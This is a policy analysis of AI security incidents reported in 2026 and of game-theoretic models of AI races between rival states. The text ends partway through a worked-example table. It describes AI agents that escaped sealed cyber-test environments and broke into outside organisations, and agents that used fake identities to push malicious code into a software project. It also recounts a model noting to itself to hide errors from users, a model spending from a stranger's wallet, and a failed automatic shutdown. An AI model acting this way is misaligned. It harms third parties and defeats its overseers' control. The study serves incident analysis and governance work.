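# Disclosed AI security incidents and international cooperation on dual-use AI

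## The question and the distinctions it depends on

In July 2026 two competing American AI developers admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, published its account on July 21, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on July 30. Two months later Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Does shared acknowledgement of this kind make it easier for rival states to coordinate, or does it deepen their mistrust and speed up an arms race? Much of the difficulty is that both admissions came from companies under one government, while the coordination would have to happen between two.

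### Terms

Artificial intelligence is a dual-use technology because it has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. European Union export law applies the term to items, including software, that have both civil and military uses, as EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* explains. In a wider sense, the term also covers criminal and terrorist uses. The same skill is often useful for both attack and defence. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models. Their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, and such filters cannot distinguish defenders from attackers, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains.

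A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its time. *California SB 53* (2025) defines the term as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has yearly revenue above $500 million. Because fixed figures go out of date, the law requires a yearly review of these definitions from 2027.

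A security incident is an event in which an AI system, or someone attacking or misusing one, gains access or causes effects that nobody authorised. Legal definitions are narrower. Under California law, the theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Catastrophic harm also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien (2026) judge that the Hugging Face breach probably falls below the reporting thresholds of this law and similar laws in Illinois and New York.

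Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a much broader definition of an incident. He counts any event, including a near miss, that weakens a claim in a developer's "national security case", a structured argument that a system poses no national security risk once released. But his scheme covers only publicly released systems, so it would exclude one of the models that entered Hugging Face, which was an internal prototype. Two governments can therefore promise to report "incidents" and mean quite different events. According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, neither Washington nor Beijing explained the word when they announced their channel.

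Three more terms describe how information about an incident is shared. A third-party disclosure is a public report by someone other than the developer, such as Hugging Face's post of July 16. A self-disclosure is a public report by the developer, such as OpenAI's post of July 21. A notification is a direct message to an affected party or a government, and it need not become public. On July 27, three days before it published anything, Anthropic notified the organisations its models had entered.

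### Accident, misuse and theft

An accident is an incident in testing or use that nobody intended. The July breaches were accidents in this sense, although OpenAI and Anthropic had set their models to break into something as a test of hacking skill. Neither company meant the target to be a real organisation. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, stresses that no human directed the OpenAI intrusion.

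Deliberate misuse or attack has a person behind it. Covino and colleagues describe a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign of November 2025 in which people directed and oversaw Anthropic's model Claude, though it carried out most of the operations by itself.

Stealing a model means copying its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs. The thief can then run the model without the developer's safeguards. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) place weight theft among the few events that should involve other countries immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, because the developer who notices the copying is unlikely to see what the thief does afterwards. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, uses only two categories, research accidents and deliberate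 attacks using AI. Theft fits neither very well, because the model is the target rather than the tool.

These differences affect how a disclosure changes relations between rivals. A company that admits an accident incriminates itself, but one that reports misuse or theft usually accuses someone else, and between the United States and China the accused may well be on the other side. The number of disclosures could therefore rise while relations get worse.

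Accidents and attacks also call for different responses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) contrasts circuit breakers, which halt a system and can be reset by its operators, with the escalating measures suited to an adversary, each of which should stay in force until the defender is confident that the adversary is contained. A government that mistakes an accident for an attack will choose the measures that are harder to undo.

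### Why an accident can look like an attack

The organisation or state affected by an incident has little evidence beyond its own logs, which record actions, not intentions. On July 16 Hugging Face described an "attacker" that had harvested credentials, moved through several internal clusters over a weekend and run its command system from public services. Any competent intelligence service might have left the same traces. The company did not know which model was involved and reported the breach to law enforcement, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) identifies as the FBI. On July 20 the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classed the breach as harm by an autonomous agent, whose owner was still unidentified.

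For most of that time the owner knew no more. Covino and colleagues date the models' escape to around July 9, the attack to July 11–13, and OpenAI's first evidence of the escape to July 18 or 19. It seems that for most of a week nobody could have told the victim that the attack was an accident, so a hotline between governments would have had no information to pass on.

The confusion was harmless because the victim and the operator were both American. Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, told the *Washington Post*, "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare." NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* builds a scenario on that remark. In it, an unknown group uses an AI agent to black out part of the American power grid, commentators hostile to China blame Beijing on circumstantial evidence, and a president retaliates.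 Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* objected that Washington would be unlikely to mistakenly blame China for such an attack, and that retaliation for cyberattacks has tended to stay limited anyway. NonZero replies that this assumes a president who appoints capable analysts and listens to them.

The Hugging Face case only partly supports Joshi's first point. The correct attribution came five days after the victim went public, but it came because OpenAI admitted responsibility. The case provides no evidence about the size of any retaliation, since there was no foreign government to retaliate against.

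Nuclear weapons pose less of this problem. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that a nuclear attacker has little chance of staying hidden from launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics, whereas AI might help to obscure who carried out an attack. The risk grows when the AI system belongs to a military. Chris Meserole has argued that if a military AI caused an accident that another state mistook for aggression, calming the situation would be exceedingly difficult. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites him in support of setting up lines of communication before such weapons are in use.

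### Who hears an admission

An admission has at least four audiences: the public, other developers, the developer's own government and a rival government. The same facts can reach one of these audiences without reaching the others.

A company can tell a government about an incident without telling the public. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got past blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on September 10. Six days later, it published six reports on misbehaving models, but the Australian case did not appear to be among them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

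OpenAI's July post did not give other developers the information they needed. A member of the public may be content to learn that the models got out, but a competitor running similar tests has to know how. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that industry executives were still pressing for that information three days after the admission. Developers can also share information with each other without making it public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a March 2025 agreement under which the industry body's members exchange findings on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The six companies in the pilot are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all American-owned.

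The developer's own government tends to learn more, and to learn it privately. President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed on the OpenAI incident by July 23, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites an unnamed source as saying that the company had been in touch with the US government since learning of the breach. Laws can create the same asymmetry. Under California law, critical incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests.

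The rival government here is China's, and its officials could certainly see the blog post about the July breach. After the commercial models refused, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable Chinese model, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, reads this as a sign of how entangled the US and Chinese AI industries are. But the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, so its use sent none of the attack data to its makers or to the Chinese government.

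That post disclosed a containment failure and also stated that OpenAI's models could find and exploit unknown flaws in real systems without seeing their source code. A reader worried about safety will focus on the failure, while a defence ministry may be more interested in the capability. The developer cannot tell the public about the failure while hiding the capability from the ministry.

### How much cooperation

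"Cooperation" can mean anything from a meeting to an inspection, so anyone who claims that disclosure promotes it has to specify which level they mean. The levels below run from weak to strong.

| Level | What two rival states do | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Exchange views on the risks | Very little; either can stop at any time |
| Notifying | Tell each other about serious incidents | Reporting at home, an agreed threshold, staff to send and receive messages |
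| Sharing safety methods | Exchange ways of testing and containing models | Helping a competitor, perhaps at the price of showing how one's own systems work |
| Common rules | Hold their developers to the same standards | Commitments that constrain both |
| Verified limits | Cap what they build and let the other side check | Inspection, or some other proof of compliance |

Talking and notifying are confidence-building measures, steps short of arms control that reduce the chance of rivals misreading each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before notification could work, each government would need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The table is ordered by how much a state gives up, and events need not follow that order. For example, American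 companies were exchanging safety findings among themselves in 2025, before Washington and Beijing had even agreed to a channel.

### Two hypotheses

On the hopeful view, disclosure helps because it changes what each side believes about the other. Suppose both states would prefer joint restraint, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A damaging admission by one side then suggests to the other that its rival also has trouble controlling its systems, and so has its own reason to want limits. The first company to disclose an incident may also make it easier for the next. If this is right, other developers should report more incidents after a prominent admission, including incidents that no victim had noticed. Definitions should converge, first among companies and then between governments. States should begin to notify each other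 directly and, in time, move further down the table. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure and urged other laboratories to do the same. This fits the first prediction, but it involves only two companies in one country.

The pessimistic view starts from the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. When a rival learns from a disclosure that a model can break into well-defended systems and that its owner cannot fully control it, the rival has two reasons to build defences, and the same work produces offensive tools. Disclosure also gives critics at home and abroad material to use, and other companies see how it can hurt the company that discloses. If this view is right, governments should first accuse each other, citing the other's incidents as proof of recklessness or as cover for espionage. Secrecy should then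 increase, with incidents reported later and in less detail. Racing should also speed up, with more spending, shorter testing and less willingness to slow down.

Both could be true at once, since companies might become more open with each other while their governments grow more suspicious. Disclosure may also make little difference, with states talking or racing for reasons of trade and military planning that would have applied anyway. So if an agreement follows a disclosure by two months, the timing alone is weak evidence that the disclosure caused it.

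Testing the prediction of faster racing also requires a baseline, which is in dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It also notes that Washington has allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. Rapid AI development after July 2026 would therefore be weak evidence for the prediction unless it were faster, or less careful, than the path both countries were already on.

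Secrecy is even harder to measure, because a developer that hides its incidents looks from outside like one that has none. Of the three organisations Claude entered, Anthropic had contacted two by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had kept quiet, those breaches might never have been counted. The best check on the pessimistic prediction is therefore whether victims, testers and governments keep revealing incidents that developers knew about and had not reported.

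## What the developers disclosed in 2026

Developers had admitted before July 2026 that their models misbehaved, though mostly in technical documents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by an independent evaluator of AI models, draws 21 incidents from the documents that Anthropic publishes with new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more anonymously. That summer, developers began to say publicly, under their own names, that their models had entered other organisations' systems, and outsiders began to report incidents that developers had not disclosed. The table lists the main cases in the order they became public.

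| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | Notice to those affected | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face | July 8–13 | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20 | July 20 | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | From April | Anthropic, July 23–24 | July 27 | Anthropic, July 30 |
| OpenAI models enter an unnamed institution's website | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI, week of August 3 |
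| Agents target strangers during a British government test | July 25–28 | UK AI Security Institute, July 28 | Before August 4 | The institute, August 4 |
| Meta model enters an unnamed company | Unclear | Irregular, a testing firm | Unclear | The Information, then Meta, August 5 |
| OpenAI agents post to a dormant German wiki | Before September | Outside researchers, though OpenAI already knew | Unclear | The researchers, September 4; OpenAI, September 5 |
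| 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page | January to October 6, mostly May and June | Mostly OpenAI, often months later | Varied | Mostly OpenAI, by mid-October |

### The breach at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, its agents (models set up to work through long tasks on their own) reached the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and published its account on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network, and on July 20 its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI disclosed its findings to Hugging Face that day and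 to the public on July 21.

Accounts differ on who discovered the activity. OpenAI's first post credited its own security team, but Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, wrote that OpenAI did not know of the hack until Hugging Face informed it weeks later. The dates fit neither version well. Hugging Face found the break-in, OpenAI found its agents misbehaving on its own systems, and the two companies matched their evidence a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server, so it might have identified the source by itself. The breach was already public by July 20, and OpenAI probably could not have hidden its part in it, so its quick admission was less voluntary than it looked at the time.

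The technical report is more damaging than the July post because it lists warnings that OpenAI had missed. Around May 26, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced an alert from a monitoring tool to the same hacking test that later led to the Hugging Face incident, but the on-call staff said the run did not need to stop. After another alert on July 5, responders found evidence that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took that server offline and told the software's maker about the flaw on July 6. It resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

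OpenAI now concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It did not mention any of them in its July 21 post, which it labeled preliminary. If it had published the May sightings at the time, other developers would have had eight more weeks to check their own tests. The breaches at Anthropic suggest that earlier notice would have been useful.

### How one admission led to others

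On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching their records for the same problem, a model reaching the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. It found three breaches, all identified by July 24, involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. In the worst breach, Claude attacked the same company in four separate runs and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, the victim was a security company that Claude had not been targeting.

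The earliest of these breaches happened in April. Anthropic and Irregular, the Israeli firm that built the test environments, missed them for about three months. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them either.

This is the clearest case in the record of one disclosure causing another. Anthropic has said twice that OpenAI's admission prompted its search. It began the search within two days and looked for exactly what OpenAI had described. Anthropic might have found the breaches anyway, but its usual practice gives little reason to think it would have done so soon. It explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact.

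Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the fault in the test set-up before Anthropic's review. Business Standard's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* reports that Irregular confirmed the same fault led to a breach by Muse Spark 1.1, a model made by Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta learned of that breach from Irregular. Irregular probably could not have warned Meta until Anthropic found the fault, and Anthropic was searching only because of OpenAI. A person familiar with the matter also linked the same test to a second OpenAI breach, of an unidentified institution's website, which OpenAI disclosed in the week of August 3. Meta's statement came 20 days after Hugging Face's post.

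Meta's disclosure was the least voluntary. Mann broke the story on August 5 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, one of whom said that the model had also changed things inside the victim's systems. A Meta spokesman confirmed the breach later that day and promised a full retrospective once the company had the facts. Two days later, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026), relying on press reports of the breach, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. She asked when Meta had detected the breach, when it had told the victim, and whether any of its models had done such a thing before. Anthropic had included most of the equivalent dates in its first post.

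In a separate incident on July 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff stopped the tests within about an hour and reviewed all 122 runs, which covered seven models. In ten runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm and published its report a week after noticing the traffic.

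The institute had deliberately given its models internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. The behaviour began on July 25, four days after OpenAI's admission and two days after Anthropic had halted its own hacking tests in response. This timing suggests that disclosure does not always spread lessons quickly. The institute admits that it did not revisit its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved. It may not have seen that OpenAI's warning applied to it, because OpenAI's post described an escape from a sealed environment and the institute had never sealed its own.

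Disclosure also helped competitors with research. Anthropic suspected that training tasks which models could solve by cheating had contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a large model on 80 such tasks and placed it in simulations based partly on the OpenAI and British cases. The model tried to break out and attacked simulated outside systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave as much in the same hacking simulations. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing the details that Anthropic used.

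The company's later account of its breaches was also more critical than its first. On July 30 it judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means that a model acts as its makers intend. A month later it also named two alignment problems: models that explained away evidence that their targets were real, and models willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The harsher second account is some evidence that companies don't disclose only to protect their reputations.

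### OpenAI's growing list

OpenAI was less open about later incidents. On September 4, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective published evidence that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged a day later that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. OpenAI had known about the incident, but outsiders made it public. The same thing happened later that month, when Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare portal breach.

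In the reply printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that it had considered the wiki episode similar to examples of misbehaviour it had already shared, and that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such episodes. This explanation is plausible, since a developer studying a pattern of behaviour may see no need to publish every instance of it. But the owner of a defaced website cares about one particular instance, and this approach lets the developer decide which instances the public sees.

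On September 16, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing such behaviour and published six new cases. Some had no outside victim. In one, a model wrote notes reminding itself to hide errors from users, and in another, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its constraints. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CBS News (*OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*) that the framework might push other developers to do the same, but that the process remained internal and voluntary.

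*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the list had grown to 19 by October 16. Most of the cases dated from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. The four newest all happened in June, but the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. The total includes cases that were not break-ins, and it covers only those that OpenAI had found, judged worth reporting and written up.

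The time between discovery and publication also seems to have grown. OpenAI published the Hugging Face breach a day after tracing it, Anthropic took six days to publish its three, and the British institute took seven days. The cryptocurrency payment happened on June 26, OpenAI discovered it in September, and the public learned of it in mid-October. The pessimistic hypothesis predicts later reporting, but there are more mundane explanations. No victim had already gone public, the cases were smaller, and there were many more of them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had been slower than it would have liked, and cited the large volume of activity logs and the work with affected organisations. OpenAI was also disclosing kinds of behaviour that it probably would not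 have disclosed a year earlier.

In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, published on September 26, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, the largest number in the record. This total is far larger than the list of 19 because it counts episodes more broadly. It includes failed attempts, and most of the episodes had caused no real-world harm, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Some came from tests in which companies deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to break out in 1.5% of the runs of a test that it could not complete any other way, according to Asianet Newsable. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts with no outside victims.

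The number of organisations OpenAI has contacted is a better guide to the effect on outsiders. On July 28 the company described a "small number" of further cases, including four accounts on four services that its agents had used during the Hugging Face attack. By the start of October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

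On July 25, OpenAI also halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. On August 18, it announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's safety policy required a pause because another unreleased model, Astra, had reached the policy's "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. After that pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to the statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

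On September 20, a research model in training got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. The company then suspended training and testing of its most capable models. The pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI was willing to slow down somewhat after incidents, but much weaker evidence that publicity was the reason, since the company attributed one pause to an internal threshold and another to a new failure.

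### Developers that did not look

Anthropic needed about a day to find breaches that had gone unnoticed since the spring. Another developer's silence is therefore hard to interpret. The company may have searched and found nothing, found something and not disclosed it, or never searched.

Victims will not reliably detect these attacks. Hugging Face caught its intruder, but it is a technology company with its own AI-assisted detection, and the attack involved many thousands of actions over a weekend. Anthropic's models used basic techniques against their victims, such as guessing weak passwords, and the attacks ended once the models had finished or stopped trying. A small organisation with weak passwords is also unlikely to have anyone monitoring its logs.

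At Anthropic's rate of one breach in about 23,500 runs, a developer that has disclosed nothing would most likely have no breaches to report after a thousand comparable runs, but should expect about four after 100,000. These figures are rough, because four of Anthropic's six breaches hit the same company and all six depended on one contractor's mistake. At the British institute, where internet access was open by design, ten of 122 runs went wrong. The rate clearly depends far more on the set-up than on the number of runs, and outsiders rarely know the set-up.

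Every organisation that has described such a search found something, but one that found nothing would have little reason to announce it. The Anthropic and Meta cases and OpenAI's second breach all appear to go back to the same fault at Irregular, so they are closer to one observation than to three. Any developer that ran hacking tests through Irregular in the first half of 2026, or that reviewed only samples of its transcripts, may well have had breaches it did not know about. The record contains almost no information about developers that used other contractors and reviewed their transcripts more strictly.

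Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have no entry in the table. According to Martin, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, have both supported calls for a slowdown. Google's leaders also signed an open letter in September about the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks. These statements were about danger in general and do not show whether either company has reviewed its own test records. Google DeepMind belongs to the industry's information-sharing agreement, so it may have told competitors things it has not told the public.

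### The missing Chinese half

None of the self-disclosures in the table came from a Chinese developer. The Chinese case that became public concerns Kimi K3, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. A US firm, not Moonshot, reported the model's escape, which harmed no third party.

That contrast supports only limited conclusions. With no outside victim, Moonshot had nobody to notify, and before September American developers also tended to report such episodes only in technical documents or not at all. Outsiders report on American models too, as the British institute did. A company that says nothing publicly may still have reported privately to its own government. The warnings that spread from OpenAI to Anthropic to Meta travelled partly through a contractor that all three used. A Chinese developer that did not use this contractor would have avoided the fault and also missed the warning.

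Still, the two countries' positions differ in a way that affects trust. After the British institute published its findings, Anthropic discussed the case openly in its own post, and both American developers worked with the institute on the investigation. The institute had tested their models as a trusted partner, with access the developers had agreed to. An American firm that reports on a Chinese competitor's model has no such agreement. It loses nothing by publishing and may gain commercially, and officials in Beijing can dismiss its report as an accusation. A self-disclosure is harder to dismiss because it hurts the company that makes it.

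"Shared acknowledgement" is therefore a fair description of what happened among American companies, with some reservations. Three competitors admitted to the same kind of event within 15 days, and two of them later published much longer and less flattering accounts. But OpenAI made its disclosure after its victim had spoken, and Meta made its own after a leak. Only Anthropic searched for unreported breaches and then published them without being prompted by a victim or a journalist. Even so, Anthropic praised OpenAI's openness while listing four ways in which its own incidents differed, most of which favored Anthropic.

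By the autumn of 2026, Chinese officials could read detailed American accounts of failed containment, missed alarms and models able to break into well-defended systems. American officials had no comparable account from a Chinese developer. They could not tell whether Chinese companies had fewer incidents, ran fewer tests or were withholding what they found, and each possibility would call for a different policy.

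## What formal models predict

When a developer admits that its models broke into someone else's computers, a rival state learns that the technology is dangerous, probably to everyone, since the rival trains similar systems and may have the same trouble with them. That is a reason to slow down, at least if others will too. But the rival also learns that the developer's models are powerful enough to do the damage, which is a reason to hurry because it makes falling behind worse.

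A formal model of a race represents the rivals as players with a few choices and a payoff for each outcome. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. The published models differ on whether news of danger or news of power matters more, partly because some models leave one of them out.

### Why knowing a rival's strength can raise the danger

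*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a ceiling μ, and each team picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

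A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The ceiling μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by taking fewer safety precautions.

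Each team can improve its chance of winning by slightly lowering its safety level, but doing so makes its victory more dangerous. How much safety a team gives up depends on what the teams know, and Armstrong and his co-authors analyze three conditions.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. An organisation can be in this position if it knows its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. All teams then choose the same safety level, which is μ/(en) for n teams, or total safety if that figure exceeds 1. Two teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1) choose a level of one half when μ = 1.

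If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. A team of capability x picks a safety level of x/(en − e + 1). The most capable team always wins, so the winner takes high risks only when every team is weak.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must lower its own safety level to just under s − Δ, which is also the probability that its AI would work. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. These payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level and the runner-up doesn't try to overtake. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) therefore runs a 70% risk of disaster, however capable the two teams are.

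For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (e = 1), μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Full enmity (e = 1), μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5), μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which is why the paper describes information as a hazard. But a frontier developer in 2026 had a fair idea of its own capability, so the last two columns are the relevant comparison for disclosure. They show that openness increases the danger when rivals are bitter enemies and skill matters, but can reduce it when enmity is milder.

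An admitted breach can reveal both a rival's capability and the danger of the technology, but *Racing to the Precipice* models only the first kind of news. Learning a rival's capability moves teams from the case where each knows only its own capability to the case where each knows everyone's. The model has no room for news of danger because its teams already know exactly how a given safety level translates into a chance of disaster. A developer that discovers a breach three months late has just learned that it did not know this. The model therefore does not predict how rivals would act if such news led them to think their precautions were weaker than they had supposed.

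### When openness lowers the risk

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the safety choice, the enmity and the three conditions but let luck affect who wins. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a lead matters. When decisiveness is zero, chance alone determines the winner. As it rises, smaller and smaller leads are enough to decide the race, and in the limit their model becomes the one above.

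When luck plays a part, rivals who learn that they are far apart in capability compete less, because the weaker one sees that cutting corners will not close the gap. But rivals who learn that they are close cut more corners. In the case the article plots, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge above a decisiveness of about 6 and safer below it. This is because closely matched rivals quickly stop cutting corners once it gains them little, while rivals who have to guess each other's capabilities adjust more slowly.

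Four historical cases illustrate the argument. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production and hid the real figures. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Sputnik showed publicly that the two powers were close in rocketry, and it turned a neglected American satellite programme into a race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states can see how far behind the nuclear powers they are and do not try to catch up.

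Emery-Xu and colleagues picked one case for each combination of large or small gap and public or private knowledge, so the cases illustrate their model but don't test it. Fear of retaliation would explain most states' restraint under the treaty about as well as the model does. The missile case is still instructive, because the harm came from a claim of strength that nobody could check. A breach report is more like Sputnik, because the victim can confirm from its own logs what the AI models did.

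Whether such a report calms or alarms a rival then depends on what it reveals about the gap between them. A state that learns it is too far behind to catch up may stop competing, while one that learns it is nearly level is more likely to hurry. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. The report may also change how decisive the race looks. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides still published their results. As the uncertainty shrank, the Americans and British came to see the race as winnable, spent far more and worried less about safety. A breach that reveals a sudden jump in ability could have the same effect on a government that had thought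 winning was a long way off.

Two extensions of the model are closer to the events of 2026. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. The first extension lets the loser's tests cause one too, and all sides then take less care because each captures only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This fits the summer's breaches, which happened during tests at several companies long before anyone had won. The second extension varies how strongly states want to avoid a disaster. When they want to avoid one more on average, safety rises or stays the same. The article uses this result to compare democracies with autocracies, but the result should hold for anything that makes governments fear an accident more, including a credible report of one.

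### A worked example

A smaller game can hold both pieces of news at once. The numbers that follow are an illustration and estimate nothing.

Two states each choose to race or to restrain themselves. The prize is W, and each state loses L in a disaster, with L fixed at 50 throughout. The chance of a disaster is p if one state races and p + 0.05 if both do. If neither races, there is no risk and each gets W/2. If only one races, it takes the whole prize but exposes both to the risk, so it gets W − pL and the other gets −pL. If both race, each gets W/2 − (p + 0.05)L.

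| Outcome | Before disclosure: W = 10, p = 0.05 | Disclosure raises the risk: W = 10, p = 0.15 | It raises the prize as well: W = 20, p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 10/2 = 5 each | 10/2 = 5 each | 20/2 = 10 each |
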